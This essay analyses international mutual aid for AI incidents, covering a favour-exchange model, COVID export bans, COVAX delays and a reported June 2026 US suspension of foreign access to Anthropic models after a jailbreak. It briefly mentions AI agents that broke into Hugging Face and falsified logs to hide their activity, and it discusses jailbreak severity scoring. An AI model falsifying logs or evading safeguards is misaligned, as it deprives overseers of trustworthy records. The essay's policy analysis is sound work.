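Suppose two parties deal with each other every year. Each needs help with probability *p* in any year, but they never both need it at once. When one helps the other, the receiver gains *b* and the giver loses *c*, so each party gains an average of *p*(*b* − *c*) a year. Let *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a party puts on next year compared with this one. It is low if leaders care little about the future or doubt that the arrangement will last.

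If a party that refuses never gets help again, refusing costs it the average gain from every later year. That adds up to *δp*(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *δ*), so helping pays if

*c* ≤ *δp*(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *δ*).

In the table, help is always worth 10 to the receiver.

| Case | Cost of helping now | Value of future help | Does helping pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 5%, *δ* = 0.9 | 1 | 4.05 | Yes |
| *p* = 1%, *δ* = 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 | No |
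| *p* = 5%, *δ* = 0.9, and both parties need the chips | 4 | 2.7 | No |
| *p* = 5%, *δ* = 0.7 | 1 | 1.05 | Barely |
| Giver needs help in 1% of years, receiver in 5%, *δ* = 0.9 | 1 | 0.45 | No |

Parties have less reason to keep the promise when emergencies are rare, because the giver may wait a century for the favour to be returned. If helping means a loss of 1 to the giver, the promise holds only if each party expects to need help at least once in about 81 years. The promise is also weaker when an emergency affects several parties at once, because the giver wants the chips for its own networks. If that raises the loss to 4, each party must expect to need help about once every 13 years. Members of a compute reserve would therefore have the least reason to honour it in a rare and widespread emergency, when it would matter most.

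The last row roughly describes a small state asking for help from a country with a large AI developer. Fafchamps describes a similar problem in villages, where younger people could gain by abandoning the old, who need more help than they are likely to live to repay. He suggests that this may be why many such societies leave the old in control of land and livestock. Money or evidence about incidents could give a small state similar leverage.

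### Reputation, routine favours and other omissions

The model has only two parties, but other countries would notice a refusal. *Cooperation and Cognition in Social Networks* focuses on cases where two people could not sustain an exchange of favours without their ties to others. In the 1 percent case, future help from one partner is worth 0.81. If a second, similar partner would also stop helping, a country that refused would lose future help worth 1.62, which is more than it would give up by helping.

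Routine favours can support the rare large one in the same way. Suppose each party also needs a small favour every other year on average, such as a warning or a quick software check. If the favour is worth 1 and costs 0.2, future exchanges of this kind are worth 3.6. Adding this to the 2.7 in the shared emergency gives 6.3, which exceeds the cost of 4. Monthly reports and small loans of chips are therefore useful for this reason as well as for keeping contact lists up to date.

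But both calculations depend on a threat that the other parties may not carry out. After a refusal, they would still benefit from exchanging small favours with the party that refused, and might forgive it within a month. Countries also deal with each other over trade, defence and much else. These links can make a refusal more damaging to the country that refuses, but they can also bring unrelated disputes into the arrangement.

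### Masks and vaccines

The model predicts refusals in emergencies like COVID-19, when every country needs the same goods at once. In early March 2020, Germany banned most exports of protective equipment and France requisitioned masks. Italy, which had the worst outbreak in Europe, had asked its EU partners for supplies, but on 10 March its ambassador to the EU wrote that no member state had responded. By late April, the World Trade Organization counted 80 countries and customs territories that had restricted exports of medical goods.

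The EU's members, however, soon began to help each other. On 15 March the EU began to require licences for exports of protective equipment to countries outside it, and four days later Germany lifted its ban. France and Germany sent masks to Italy, and German hospitals took in more than 200 patients from France, Italy and the Netherlands. The two-party model would not predict such a quick recovery, which most likely happened because these countries had a shared market, a shared court and decades of other business to protect. Even so, help came weeks late, which would be too slow for a hospital network under attack.

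COVAX, the international scheme that bought vaccines for poorer countries, had weaker means of holding its suppliers to their promises. It relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India, a private manufacturer. The vaccine alliance Gavi and the Gates Foundation had provided $300 million in advance to speed up production of up to 200 million doses. When infections surged in March 2021, India's government held back exports, and the Serum Institute did not resume deliveries to COVAX until late November. Partly because of this delay, COVAX shipped its billionth dose only in January 2022, though it had aimed to deliver two billion by the end of 2021.

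Other governments were generally more willing to share vaccines when they had less to lose. In March 2021 Italy blocked 250,000 doses of AstraZeneca's vaccine on their way to Australia, because its own deliveries were late and Australia had few infections. That month the United States agreed to lend about four million doses of the same vaccine to Canada and Mexico. American regulators had not authorised it, so the United States was giving up very little.

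Paying a reluctant owner in advance gives it extra reason to deliver in an emergency only if it must return the money when it refuses. In the shared emergency in the table, a refundable payment of 1.3 units would close the gap between the cost of 4 and the future help worth 2.7. Even a refundable payment would not have been enough in India, where the government, rather than the manufacturer, stopped the exports.

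### The suspension of June 2026

The US government has already cut off foreign access to an AI company's models at short notice. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* puts the group at around 50 organisations.

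According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a government order at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer, including Americans, from both models. Its other models stayed available. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

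The government had a serious reason to act quickly. It had learned that Amazon researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and the underlying model is extremely good at finding and exploiting software flaws. If attackers could have used that ability freely, even a day's delay might have done serious harm. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the technique exposed nothing unique to the model, and that several weaker models could find the same flaws. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion, though it says that government researchers also found its safeguards very strong.

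Close allies had no special protection. *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the order baffling, partly because many allied governments were already using Mythos to look for flaws in critical systems. Mythos 5 was three days old, so most of that work had probably begun with an earlier version. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. The British government spent the weekend asking for an exemption, but *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) cites a single unnamed source close to Trump, who told The Telegraph there was "zero chance".

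On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after the order. That day, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for more partners, including the international ones.

The United States broke no agreement, because it had promised these users nothing. Still, the order would have been disastrous for country B if its hospitals had been running a defensive system on one of these models. They would have lost the system on a Friday evening, without warning, and the company could not lawfully have made an exception. Any foreign engineers the company had assigned to help would have lost access too.

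### Legal authority before the emergency

Governments can remedy this by granting legal authority in advance. The emergency licence already suggested for lending chips could also cover access to models. It would have to name the foreign responders who may use a restricted model and the foreign staff who may help them. The government could also promise responders a day's notice and a reason before withdrawing access, unless they were misusing the model.

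An agreed measure of severity would make that promise easier to give. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have begun drafting a way to score jailbreaks on four questions:

- How much does the technique add to what existing tools can do?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much skill and effort does it take to use in an attack?
- How easily can someone else find it?

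Under such a scale, a minor jailbreak might lead to closer monitoring of emergency users instead of a shutdown. But companies are drafting the scale that governments would use to judge those companies' products, and using it would be voluntary.

A licence is also still a promise by the government that issued it. EU law already restricted export bans between members in March 2020, but it contained an exception for public health. Washington would almost certainly insist on a similar exception for national security. After the June order, Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) advised lawyers to review clauses on export controls and suspension. It also described a proposed EU law meant to ensure that access to important AI does not depend on foreign states. Such a law could help Europe build or buy alternatives, but it could not force Washington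 to release an American model.

### Would help make people careless?

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when somebody else will bear part of the loss. Fafchamps notes that villagers may be tempted to work less if they can rely on their neighbours for food. Similarly, a hospital network could spend less on security if it expected foreign engineers to rescue it.

Suppose a breach would cost the network 100 units, and spending 3 units a year on security would reduce the yearly chance of one from 10 to 5 percent. The spending saves 5 units a year on average, so it is worthwhile. If foreign helpers would repair 60 percent of the damage for free, the spending saves the network only 2 units a year, and it may not bother. Charging the network more than 20 units for the help would make the spending worthwhile again.

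A charge like that might also stop a poor hospital from asking for help, on top of the stigma that already discourages borrowers. The company in country A is the party whose care matters most, because it decides how closely to monitor its agents, and foreign help could reduce the damage it has to pay for. Billing the responsible developer for the whole rescue would be better, but the prospect of a large bill gives a developer another reason to hide an incident that only it has detected. The parties could charge much less if the developer reported the incident within a day of finding it.

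They would also have to guard against exaggerated requests. Fafchamps explains that villagers rely on signs of need that everyone can see. A neighbour's crops are easy to judge, but income from trade or work elsewhere is not, so a village may have to limit its help to people who farm. If villagers can learn too little from the signs, mutual insurance can hardly work. The equivalents for AI would be software that records what borrowed chips are used for and yearly inspections of members' security. But inspections can miss a lot, and a member with embarrassing weaknesses may refuse them.

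It is hard to say how serious moral hazard would be for AI, because there is no AI mutual-aid agreement to learn from. Hospitals would still have strong reasons to avoid an outage that endangered patients, even if the repairs were free. Developers with little to lose from damage abroad are a greater worry, and they may already be taking too little care without any promise of help.

### Deception and spying

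A hostile government could report a false incident to make a rival shut down useful systems, or pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. It could also use a real incident to gather intelligence, by asking for sensitive logs or sending an engineer who leaves spyware in a hospital network.

Governments have spied under cover of international missions before. In January 1999, American officials acknowledged that the United States had done so in Iraq during United Nations weapons inspections. The inspections had a genuine purpose, but the disclosure supported Iraq's complaints and made the inspections harder to defend. Suspicion between the United States and China is already high. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Nvidia's chief executive had just resigned over a scandal with an alleged Chinese spy when Trump and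 Xi met in Shenzhen. Even if such an allegation is false, officials who read about it will be reluctant to send a rival any technical details.

Limited disclosure would reduce the danger. In its first message, a developer could send the times of the intrusion, the internet addresses involved and the traces to look for in the victim's network, but withhold the agent's instructions and details of the model. If the victim needed more, an examiner whom both sides trusted could read the logs on the developer's premises and report only what was relevant. This approach would work fairly well for finding and removing an intruder, but less well for establishing intent, since the evidence of intent is probably in the records the developer wants to keep secret.

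Even an honest developer may pass on false evidence. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. Technical staff at each end could compare the developer's records with the victim's, since an agent would find it harder to alter both consistently. They could also ask questions that a general official wouldn't think of, such as whether activity from the reported addresses matches the times of the outage.

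Working together regularly would give these specialists some sense of which reports to trust. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they build institutions that reduce the need for presidents to settle every dispute. But specialists can't make their leaders cooperate, as the unanswered calls to Beijing showed. An adversary could also send truthful reports for years to win the specialists' trust before sending a false one.

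### How much can rivals promise?

People who think the United States and China can manage only a warning line have a good argument. Each government wants to be stronger than the other as well as secure, and helping its rival recover would weaken its relative position. The former US official Chris McGuire argues that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation.

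Suppose each government counts 30 percent of its rival's gains as its own loss, and 30 percent of its rival's losses as its own gain. In the first case in the table, the loss from helping then rises from 1 to 4 and the value of future help falls from 4.05 to about 2.8, so a government does better by breaking its promise. A promise to share small warnings would still hold. If a warning is worth 1 to the receiver and the sender loses 0.1 by sending it, and each side needs one every other year, the sender's total loss is 0.4, and sending it protects future warnings worth about 2.8. The 30 percent is made up, but the comparison explains why rivals might exchange warnings for years and still refuse to lend each other chips.

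On this view, asking for more could endanger the warning line. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic aim is for each country to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Talks that modest are less likely to collapse over secrecy or how to share the burden.

Those who want more reply that an AI incident can threaten the helper too. Suppose that in the shared emergency, helping country B also stops an attack that would do 2 units of damage in country A. The net cost of helping falls from 4 to 2, the value of future help rises to 3.6, and country A keeps its promise. If the damage avoided were as large as the cost, country A should help even without a promise. The Federal Reserve lent dollars abroad largely for this reason. The argument is strongest for removing an agent that could spread to other networks, and weaker for rebuilding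 one hospital's booking system, which does nothing for the helper's security.

Many people who build these systems see the danger as shared. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to support an international framework that could slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. They say competitive pressure prevents any company from slowing down alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be safer if neither raced. The petition is good evidence that people with inside knowledge are worried, but the signers want restraint before an accident, which is much harder for rivals to agree on than help after one.

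According to Interfax-Ukraine, Trump said at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026 that the United States opposed any form of "globalist" regulation, or anything else that might control or restrain AI. He also accepted that AI has some bad elements that need careful handling. The best argument for his position is that global rules would bind open, law-abiding countries more tightly than secretive ones. They could also give foreign governments a say over an industry the United States leads.

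China has nearly the opposite reason to resist a slowdown. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, it said that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and it opposed exclusive groups that hold others back. If both countries slowed down now, the United States would keep its lead, and China would still lack the advanced chips that American export controls deny it. When the United States tightened its chip rules again in November, China threatened countermeasures. Verifying a slowdown would also require China to let foreigners inspect its laboratories.

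Neither government's objection applies directly to mutual aid. Sending engineers or log files after an incident doesn't slow anyone's research, and neither does giving a hospital access to an existing model. A duty to release thousands of chips could slow research, because the owner might have to pause training a new model for two weeks. Trump could call that a restraint on American companies, and Beijing could object if the loan left a Chinese developer further behind. An agreement between the two countries on warnings, answers to each other's questions and help removing a spreading AI agent would therefore have a better chance than one on chips.

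### Starting with willing states

Countries that want to promise more could start as a small group. Members with similar risks would gain about equally, and they could check each other's security more easily than a worldwide body could. They could also refuse help to a member that broke its promise. Unlike the United States and China, they would not see every benefit to a partner as a loss for themselves.

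Being allies does not guarantee help, though. Italy's EU partners failed to respond to its first request in 2020, and Britain reportedly had no chance of an exemption in June 2026. A group of rich allies would also leave out many of the countries most likely to need help, unless its members agreed to admit them on easier terms. Without China, the group would have no agreed way to get evidence from Chinese developers.

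Members of a small group are also likely to depend on the same few American companies. If all their hospitals used one American model to defend their networks, a single order like that of June 2026 would leave every member asking for help at the same time. They could prepare by keeping a tested open-weight model on their own machines, which would probably be weaker but would keep running after such an order.
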